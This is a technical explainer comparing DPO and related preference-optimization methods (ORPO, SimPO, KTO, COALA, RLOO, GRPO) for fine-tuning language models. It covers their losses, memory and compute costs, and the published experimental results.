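DPO needs no reward model, so it skips the stage in which RLHF trains one. It also needs no value model and no sampling during training. It still needs preference pairs, a model that has been through SFT, and a frozen copy of that model as the reference.

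Rafailov and colleagues also explain why DPO doesn't need a value model. In the RLHF objective, the term β log Z(x) measures how much reward a prompt offers under the reference model. Subtracting it from the reward does not change the best policy, but leaving it in can make the updates very noisy. PPO's value model has to learn a baseline of this kind. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted, so DPO doesn't need to estimate it.

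At the earlier count of 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one, DPO needs 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 14 GB for the reference model, or 126 GB in total. A developer can also remove the reference model from memory. The model and the dataset stay fixed during training, so the reference log-probability of each response never changes. The developer can compute these values once and store them in about 2 MB for 260,000 pairs, which reduces the total to 112 GB, the same as for SFT.

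The saving depends on the size of the removed models. The table applies the same count to the earlier 7-billion-parameter case and to InstructGPT, whose reward and value models were far smaller than its policy.

| Method | Four models of 7 billion parameters | InstructGPT's model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 3,260 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 3,150 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | 112 GB | 2,800 GB |

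DPO halves memory use in the 7-billion-parameter case but reduces it by only 3% with InstructGPT's model sizes. At those sizes, storing the reference model's log-probabilities saves more memory than removing the reward and value models.

The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes how 01.AI used DPO to train a large model. The company first ran DPO on a fixed dataset, then ran two more rounds on new responses, recomputing the reference log-probabilities before each round. It also processed the shared prompt of each pair only once, which helps most when prompts are long. To create the new pairs, it sampled 16 responses per prompt and used a reward model. This version of DPO therefore brought back sampling and a reward model, both of which the basic method removes, but kept them outside the training loop.

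*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the same use of stored log-probabilities for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose reference copy would occupy 140 GB. Its developers also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately to reduce peak memory. In a test on eight H100 GPUs, the two changes lowered memory use and barely changed the training loss.

With LoRA, DPO and PPO can need nearly the same amount of memory. The frozen base model also serves as the reference model, so DPO needs only one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 14 GB for the weights. Santacroce and colleagues' shared-model PPO needed 16 GB of model data per GPU.

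DPO runs faster than PPO mostly because it doesn't generate text during training, and much less because it does fewer calculations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. For one response, PPO generates the text (2), runs the reward and reference models (4) and trains the policy and value models (12), which makes at least 18. For a pair of responses, each of the same length, DPO runs the reference model (4) and trains the policy (12), which makes 16. The difference in running time is much larger because generation takes far more time per operation than the other steps.

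### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

DPO and RLHF share an objective, but they lead to the same policy only under certain conditions. Some reward function must explain the labelers' choices through the Bradley-Terry model. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so they count as equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Under these conditions, DPO can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could.

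The derivation also assumes the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real model's weights limit what it can represent, and training may not find the minimum of the loss. Finding the optimal policy also requires enough comparisons to determine the reward differences among all responses, which no real dataset provides.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset compares only A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 44%, 22% and 33% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 20%, 10% and 70%, because A is twice as probable as B under both. The first policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.04 and the second's is 0.30, but the loss does not reflect this difference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as including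 the KL constraint only "implicitly", through the reference model. PPO would sample C, score it and subtract a KL penalty. The score for C would be a guess, since the dataset doesn't compare C with anything, but the penalty would still discourage the policy from moving far from the reference model.

DPO can also become overconfident when each pair has few labels. If many people label a pair and 73% prefer y_w, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. If only one person has labeled it, a wider margin always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. Long enough training could then push the probability of the rejected response towards zero. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates also limit how far the policy moves, so β alone does not control the distance. A separate reward model can become just as overconfident from the same labels, but PPO still applies its KL penalty to the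 responses the policy generates.

Feng and colleagues point out that even a good fit to the labelers' choices is not quite the same as a high reward. The DPO gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, while the gradient of the true objective depends on errors in reward differences. If two responses differ by 4 points of reward and the policy implies a difference of 2, the error is 2 points but only 0.10 in probability. If they differ by 1 and the policy implies 0, the error is 1 point but 0.23 in probability, so DPO gives the smaller reward error more influence. A reward model has the same problem because it trains with the same loss. Feng and colleagues propose sampling response pairs in a way that approximately aligns the two gradients. In their tests with repeated rounds of DPO, this reduced the labeling and computation required by more than 40%.

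DPO assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference model, but public datasets often contain responses from other models. When the original SFT model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

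In the most controlled test, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue the openings of IMDb film reviews in a positive way. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference pairs, so they knew the true reward and did not need a judge. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, varying how closely the policy had to stay to the reference model. For any given KL divergence from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO. It did so even when PPO received the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole difference.

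The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

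People also compared DPO's summaries with PPO's and chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when instructed to pick a concise summary, but 47% when instructed only to pick the one that covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it agreed better with people overall. The human result supports that choice, but changing the prompt can be enough to produce a four-point lead in a GPT-4 evaluation.

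The dialogue test used Pythia 2.8B and the HH dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses, and it did about as well as best-of-128 sampling. The test had no real comparison with PPO, because the researchers found no prompt or temperature that made a public PPO model, trained by others on the same data, better than the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

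A win rate in this test does not measure accuracy. In one example, a user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The dataset's response only asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 preferred DPO's response, although that response described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time.

Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO, which makes its results more impressive. They did tune PPO for the sentiment task. However, their experiments cover only small models and a few versions of PPO, and later controlled comparisons had more mixed results.

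### RS-DPO and the hardware for a 7-billion-parameter model

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on limited hardware in *RS-DPO*. They trained Llama 2 7B on eight A100 GPUs with 40 GB each and used LoRA for both methods. To make PPO fit, they also had to store the policy and reward model in 8-bit precision. They say that on one or two moderate GPUs, PPO is unfeasible for a model of this size but DPO is still practical. But they ran all their experiments on eight GPUs and did not report peak memory or training time, so this claim is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement.

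RS-DPO combines DPO with the kind of sampling that RAFT uses. Before training, the SFT model writes 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, RS-DPO keeps those where the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response wins is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the rewards must differ by more than 1.73. From 10,300 prompts in the HH dataset, this produced 32,640 pairs, less than 3% of those possible. The reward model can be unloaded before training starts, so peak memory is the same as for ordinary DPO.

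The table shows results for the HH prompts. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of wins over an older OpenAI model on 300 questions, also judged by GPT-4.

| Training after SFT | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| SFT on the best of 16 responses | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% |
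| DPO on the best and worst of 16 responses | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% |

DPO did better when trained on pairs of the SFT model's own responses than on the same number of pairs from the dataset. This fits the assumption that pairs should come from the reference model, but two other differences may also explain the result. A reward model replaced the human labels, and the pairs contrasted the best and worst responses, which are easier to tell apart.

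Each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about 2.5 to 3 points, so RS-DPO's five-point lead over PPO is not conclusive. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it used 8-bit precision. Khaki and colleagues describe their method as robust and say it needs only one run, but its results depended on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval score to 79.7% with the HH prompts, but with prompts from another dataset, WebGPT, it reduced the score from 74.9% to 67.6%, below PPO's 69.8%.

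### Epochs, updates and convergence

DPO usually trains for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the dataset. The developer chooses this number beforehand, and the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset, so a short run of a few epochs does not show that DPO reaches a given quality sooner than PPO.

In Khaki and colleagues' experiments, DPO ran for four epochs with 64 pairs per update, or about 640 updates on the dataset's own pairs and 2,040 on the pairs from RS-DPO. PPO converged after only 150 to 200 updates with the same batch size. But each PPO update also required new responses from the model, so PPO may well have taken longer in hours. The paper doesn't report the training times needed to tell which was faster.

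Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO reached its best performance relatively quickly in the dialogue test. They base this on win rates judged by GPT-4 at several points during training, but show no PPO learning curve for comparison. The win rate dipped slightly towards the end of training, and they ask whether this could be over-optimization.

The loss is a poor measure of convergence. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 with many combinations of β and learning rate. They rated each combination from 0 for the best result at that size to 1 for the worst. The combination with the lowest loss on held-out pairs had an average rating of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the smallest model, the lowest-loss combination was the worst of all on the chat benchmarks. Although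 these ratings compare different runs, not points within one run, they make a flat loss curve weak evidence that quality has stopped improving. Measuring convergence requires repeatedly evaluating the model's responses, and reports of training time often leave out the time this takes.

### The cost of tuning

DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but they strongly affect the results. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best combination of settings scored 295 Elo points above the worst. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and a 295-point gap corresponds to winning about 84.5% of them. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst combinations left the model below its SFT starting point. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed, so chance may account for part of the spread.

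Their experiments used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation, excluding SFT and failed jobs. The table covers the main experiments, in which each run made one pass through about 259,000 pairs. The average is the training hours divided by the number of combinations.

| Qwen3 model | Combinations | Training, GPU-hours | Average per run | Evaluation, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
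| 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 23 | 410 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 32 | 356 |
| 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 99 | 723 |
| 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 105 | 500 |
| 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 165 | 614 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole search took 2,078 GPU-hours including evaluation, about 20 times as much as an average training run. The research project tested more combinations and checkpoints than most developers would. Trials also take less compute on smaller datasets. On UltraFeedback, with 60,000 pairs and a shorter length limit, a run with the same model took about 19 GPU-hours.

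Developers often copy settings from another project to avoid this cost, but the study found this unreliable. Settings that ranked high for the two smallest models tended to rank low for the three larger ones. Changing the data had an even clearer effect. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, of the nine combinations tested on both datasets, the one that did best on the main dataset did worst on UltraFeedback. The best settings also depended on the goal. At 4 billion parameters, the learning rate that worked best on knowledge and reasoning tests was five times the best rate for chat.

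These results qualify Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO needs almost no tuning. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization. On Mahadik and colleagues' main dataset, a β of 0.01 gave the best overall results at every model size. That was the lowest value they tested with most learning rates, so the best β may be lower still.

Short trial runs can reduce the computing time needed. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the leader at that point was also the best at the end, while the settings that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model performed worst. Running all 15 combinations for the 8-billion-parameter model to 30% and finishing only the leader would take about 550 GPU-hours instead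 of 1,578, although the leader at 30% would not always be the best at the end.

In simulations based on the recorded runs, search programs that learn from earlier trials found better settings than random search when they had a lot of compute. With enough compute for only about two full runs, they had no detectable advantage.

The study did not include PPO, so it cannot show which method needs more trials. But DPO makes each trial simpler, because every run can use the same pairs and, for a given SFT model, the same stored reference log-probabilities. With PPO, the model must generate its training responses again for every new setting.

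## How ORPO, SimPO and KTO drop the reference model or the pairs

DPO removes the reward model and the value model, but it still needs an SFT stage, a reference model and preference pairs. Three methods from 2024 each drop one or two of these. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into a single stage without a reference model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) keeps the SFT stage and drops the reference model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) keeps the reference model but needs only single responses labeled good or bad.

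### ORPO: SFT with a penalty

SFT trains a model to imitate good responses, but its loss doesn't penalize bad ones. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses in the HH dataset raised the log-probabilities of the rejected responses as well.

ORPO adds a penalty to correct this. For a response y, let

p(y|x) = exp( (1 / |y|) · log π(y|x) ),

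which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The odds of y are p / (1 − p), and the loss for a preference pair is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) ).

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second has the same form as DPO's loss, with log odds in place of log-ratios to the reference model. The weight λ was 0.1 for Mistral 7B and 0.2 for Llama 2 7B. Because the loss includes SFT, a developer can start from a pretrained model and train it once.

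Hong and colleagues chose odds because the same difference in probability produces a larger odds ratio than probability ratio. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, the log of the probability ratio is 0.22 and the log of the odds ratio is 0.41. The model can therefore lower the loss without pushing the rejected response's probability down very far. Pushing it down too strongly could damage a model that is still learning the basic task.

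### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

DPO training compares the policy's probability for each response with the reference model's, but the finished policy generates text without the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that this mismatch hurts quality. After DPO training, their model gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

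SimPO trains on that average directly:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

RRHF ranks responses by the same average log probability per token that SimPO uses. Without the division by length, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse text.

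The target margin γ sets how much the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. With β at 2 and γ at 1, this margin is reached when the chosen response's average token is about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's. Response quality improved as γ rose, then declined. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

### One pair under three losses

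Suppose a preference pair has a chosen response of 20 tokens and a rejected one of 10.

| Response | Average log-probability, reference model | Average log-probability, policy | Log-ratio for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −1.5 | −1.3 | +4 |
| Rejected | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1 |

With a β of 0.1, DPO's margin is 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5 and its loss is 0.47. DPO ranks the pair correctly because the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the reference model does, and the rejected response a lower one.

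Under both SimPO and ORPO, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, because the rejected response is still more probable per token. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the expression inside SimPO's σ is −2.6 + 2.0 − 1 = −1.6, and the loss is 1.78. For ORPO, p is 0.27 for the chosen response and 0.37 for the rejected one, so the odds are 0.37 and 0.58. The ranking term is 0.94, which, weighted by a λ of 0.1, adds 0.09 to an SFT loss of 1.3.

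The disagreement affects the size of the update. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.38, while the corresponding weight in SimPO is 0.83.

The opposite can also happen, because DPO measures how the policy has changed from the reference model, while SimPO and ORPO use only the policy's current probabilities. Suppose the policy's average log-probabilities per token are −0.5 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, and the reference model's are −0.4 and −1.6. The policy finds the chosen response far more probable per token, which satisfies SimPO's margin. But the chosen response has become less probable since SFT and the rejected one more probable, so DPO's margin is −0.3.

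### KTO: single responses in place of pairs

Many products collect a simpler signal than preference pairs, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, which KTO can use directly.

KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), but compares it with a common baseline instead of with another response:

- for a good response, the loss is −λ_w · σ( r̂(x, y) − z_ref );
- for a bad response, it is −λ_l · σ( z_ref − r̂(x, y) ).

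The baseline z_ref is β times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. Training raises good responses above the baseline and lowers bad ones below it. The weights λ_w and λ_l can compensate when a dataset has many more labels of one kind than the other. Meng and colleagues list the second term with a plus sign, which must be a mistake, since minimizing the term with that sign would make bad responses more probable.

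The weight DPO gives a pair approaches 1 as the pair gets further out of order. KTO's loss instead uses σ without the logarithm. Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, a response far on the wrong side of the baseline has little effect on training. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but the model also learns less from a correct label on a difficult example.

KTO reduces labeling effort but not memory use, because it still needs probabilities from the reference model. The value of z_ref also changes as the policy does, so a developer has to keep estimating it during training.

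### What the reference model used to do

Without a reference model, the loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO leaves the model freer to drift or collapse and can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training, though it gives no measurements. ORPO's SFT term gives some protection by keeping the chosen responses probable. SimPO has no such term, and Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied training data. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low in practice.

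In DPO, the reference model also adjusts the target for each pair. In the example above, it favored the rejected response by 0.6 per token, so DPO counts a smaller preference for that response as progress. SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair, however strongly the starting model favored the rejected response.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, interpret γ as a substitute for the reference model. If DPO divided its log-ratios by length, the expression inside σ would be

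β · (difference in the policy's averages) − β · (difference in the reference model's averages).

SimPO replaces the second part with the constant γ, which makes it equivalent to length-normalized DPO with an imaginary reference model that favors the chosen response by the same amount in every pair. Zhao and colleagues found support for this view when they added a margin to ordinary DPO. Performance fell steadily as the margin grew, as one would expect if the real reference model already supplied one. Their own method mixes the real reference model with the imaginary one.

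### The saving in memory and time

By the byte count given earlier, SimPO and ORPO need 11% less memory than DPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. The saving disappears if the developer stores the reference model's log-probabilities before training, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match SimPO's memory use.

Dropping the reference model also saves only a small share of memory for larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy in training takes 1,120 GB, so even the higher figure is only 11% of the memory DPO needs for both models.

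Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO halves the number of forward passes, in which a model computes probabilities for a text, from DPO's four per pair to two. Total computation falls by less, because both methods also need backward passes to compute gradients. By the earlier count, DPO uses 16 units of computation per pair, and removing the reference model saves 4 of them, or 25%.

Storing the reference log-probabilities recovers most of this saving when a developer uses the data more than once. Ten training runs of one epoch each would take 160 units per pair with ordinary DPO, 124 with stored log-probabilities and 120 with SimPO. For a single epoch, storing them saves memory but no computation.

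However, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) reports that ORPO used about 20% more computation than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and was the slowest method per epoch. The paper does not explain why. Both methods used LoRA, which already lets DPO use one base model for both the policy and the reference. ORPO's clearest saving is that it skips the separate SFT stage, but skipping it lowers quality.

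### The original quality claims

Hong and colleagues evaluated ORPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. They used the raw win rate, which doesn't correct for model judges' tendency to favor long answers. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 12.20% of comparisons, while Zephyr β, a version of Mistral trained with SFT and DPO, won 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the lead could be chance. Zephyr was also trained on different data.

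The closer comparisons in the ORPO paper used small OPT models and a reward model as the judge. On HH prompts, ORPO beat DPO in 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. The paper also includes a baseline of Llama 2 7B trained with SFT and DPO, but its outputs were unusable, which suggests that something went wrong in that run.

The SimPO experiments controlled for length on AlpacaEval 2 and added Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both. The table gives win rates for two versions of Mistral 7B, one that the researchers trained with SFT and one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

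| Method | AlpacaEval 2, own SFT | Arena-Hard, own SFT | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

The Arena-Hard figures are not controlled for length. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the methods scored nearly the same. KTO did somewhat worse than DPO in most columns, but a test on preference pairs does not measure its main advantage, which is that it can use data the other methods cannot.

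In Meng and colleagues' best-known result, Gemma 2 9B's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4% with SimPO. They used a stronger reward model to build the preference pairs for that model, so the gain is not due to the loss alone.

### Equal tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested eight losses with the same data and a similar search for good settings. They usually tried at least six values of β and several learning rates per loss, and the study took 651 GPU-days.

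They first tested ORPO's single stage, using Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback dataset. The original one-stage version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then trained with only ORPO's ranking term, the rate rose to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Merging the stages lowered the win rate by about nine points. ORPO can still work without a reference model, but it does much better with a separate SFT stage.

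The main comparison adds a separate SFT stage and a β parameter to ORPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B and on a Reddit summarization task for Llama 3.2 3B. Pairwise losses depend on the gap between two responses' scores, while pointwise losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
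| SFT only | – | 2.6% | 35.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of nearly two points either way, so DPO's interval overlaps with those of SimPO and ORPO. On the summarization task, all the losses except ASFT scored within about two and a half points of one another. The ranking also changed with the benchmark. On Mistral 7B, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard, but IPO, which trains the gap between log-ratios towards a fixed value, did best on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

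Most of the differences among pairwise losses therefore disappear with equal tuning, or are too small and inconsistent to favor one loss. The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is more robust. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard with both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B, but the 3-billion-parameter results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which does not improve their order. They did not test KTO, but it also scores responses one at a time, so it may share this weakness.

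The tuning differed somewhat between methods. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the comparison tried only one learning rate and one ratio of γ to β for SimPO, so a full search might have improved SimPO's score. DPO did best on that model with a β of 0.003, so an older comparison that kept DPO near its original settings could easily have underestimated DPO.

The reference model seemed to help when SFT data was scarce. With 1% to 5% of the SFT dataset, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the other losses. With about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

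### COALA: a convex head on a frozen model

Feng and Pilanci's two-stage method, COALA, drops the reference model and also leaves the language model frozen. It trains only a small network, called a head, on top of the language model.

1. The program runs the language model on the training text and collects its final internal representation, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. It trains a two-layer network to distinguish chosen from rejected responses.
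2. It freezes the first layer of that network and adjusts the second with a preference loss that, like SimPO's, has a margin and no reference model.

Both stages are convex optimization problems, in which any local minimum is also the global one. Training a two-layer network is not normally convex, but an established reformulation makes it convex by fixing in advance which units are active for each input. Considering every possible activation pattern would take too long, so the program samples some. Feng and Pilanci prove that training converges and report steadily rising reward margins with little tuning. The proof guarantees only that training finds the best head for its loss, not that this head leads to good text.

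Because the language model's weights don't change, the head has to guide generation. Every five tokens, the program scores a handful of candidate next tokens with the head and adjusts their probabilities to match. This adds computation to every reply, so COALA resembles MARA more than DPO. Scoring a candidate requires the language model's representation of the text with that token added, so scoring five candidates every five tokens means processing about one extra token for each token of the reply. Feng and Pilanci do not report the delay.

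COALA trained on a single RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory, while DPO and ORPO used an A100 with 40 GB. These figures are the cards' capacities, not measured peak use. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB at 16 bits, and DPO with LoRA needs only one copy of them, as COALA does. COALA's memory saving probably comes mostly from activations, because it never computes gradients through the language model.

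The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the model's answers with GPT-4's, using a GPT model as judge. EduFeedback is a set of synthetic tutoring conversations that Feng and Pilanci created. The last column gives Feng and Pilanci's count of the computation used to train on EduFeedback, in trillions of operations.

| Method | EduFeedback | IMDb | UltraFeedback | Computation |
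|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.9% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2,851 |
| ORPO | 23.9% | 12.1% | 12.9% | 12,353 |
| DPO | 40.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 10,253 |
| COALA | 40.9% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 1,805 |

COALA used about 18% as much computation as DPO by this count, but the totals are implausibly low. At about 16 billion operations per token, 1,805 trillion operations would cover about 113,000 tokens, or about two for each of the 59,000 training pairs, so the figures cannot include a full pass through the data. The methods also ran on different hardware and software. COALA should need much less computation than DPO, but how much less is unclear from these numbers.

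The quality results are also uncertain. Feng and Pilanci averaged their scores over twenty questions per judge. At a win rate of 40%, a sample of twenty has a standard error of about 11 points, larger than any of COALA's leads over DPO in the table. A blind survey, in which 107 people chose among outputs from the four methods, provides stronger evidence. COALA received 39.1% of the choices on educational questions, compared with 28.8% for DPO, and 42.7% on film reviews, compared with 24.8%. The confidence intervals overlap for the educational questions and are narrowly separated for the reviews.

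Some of the baselines look poorly tuned. In a separate test with Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO won between 0% and 18% of comparisons and did worse than the SFT model on every dataset. Feng and Pilanci attribute this to SimPO's sensitivity to its settings. Given Gorbatovski and colleagues' results, the comparison is weak evidence of how good SimPO is when well tuned.

The chosen and rejected responses in EduFeedback are also unusually easy to tell apart. The chosen response is the tutor's immediate answer, and the rejected one is the tutor's next answer in the same conversation, which often addresses a different question. On UltraFeedback, where each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, the first-stage head identified the chosen response only 57.7% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a head cannot use distinctions missing from the frozen representation. They recommend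 COALA for short, factual dialogue on limited hardware and expect full fine-tuning to do better where alignment requires deeper changes in how a model writes.

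## How RLOO and GRPO keep reinforcement learning and drop the value model

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drop the value model but, unlike DPO and its variants, keep reinforcement learning. They sample new responses at every step and learn from their rewards, comparing each reward with those of other responses to the same prompt instead of with a value model's prediction.

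### Why PPO has a value model

REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, works without a value model. It samples a response y, computes its reward R and changes the weights in the direction

( R(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where b is a baseline. Suppose all rewards lie between 5 and 6. With b at 0, every sampled response becomes more probable, and the good ones gain only slightly more than the bad ones. With b at 5.5, the good ones gain and the bad ones lose. Over many samples both settings lead to the same average update, but the second is far less noisy. The average stays the same because a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response cancels out:

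Σ_y π(y|x) · b · ∇ log π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

PPO's value model provides a separate baseline for every token. In generalized advantage estimation, a setting called λ controls how much PPO also relies on the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, PPO uses the full observed reward, which is noisy but unbiased. Lower values reduce the noise but introduce some error from the predictions.

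### The argument for doing without one

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language models don't need this trade. Noise is a serious problem when a policy starts from random weights in an unpredictable environment, but a language model already writes sensible text after SFT, and most of its probability falls on a few tokens. In their Llama model, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary together had more than 90%.

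The task is also simpler than most reinforcement learning problems, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward model scores only the finished response. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as a single action, so they don't need to predict rewards partway through.

Ahmadian et al. (2024) tested whether PPO's noise reduction helps by changing parts of PPO on Llama 7B with the HH dataset. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss terms on average, and removing it did no harm. These results suggest that PPO's noise reduction does more harm than good here. But PPO still subtracts the value model's prediction when λ is 1, so the tests don't show that a learned baseline is useless.

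### Baselines from other responses

RLOO draws k responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ_(j ≠ i) R_j.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, draws a group of G responses. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G).

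The table applies both formulas to four responses.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

For GRPO, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are ±1. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of ±0.87 instead.

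GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a response and keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, as PPO does.

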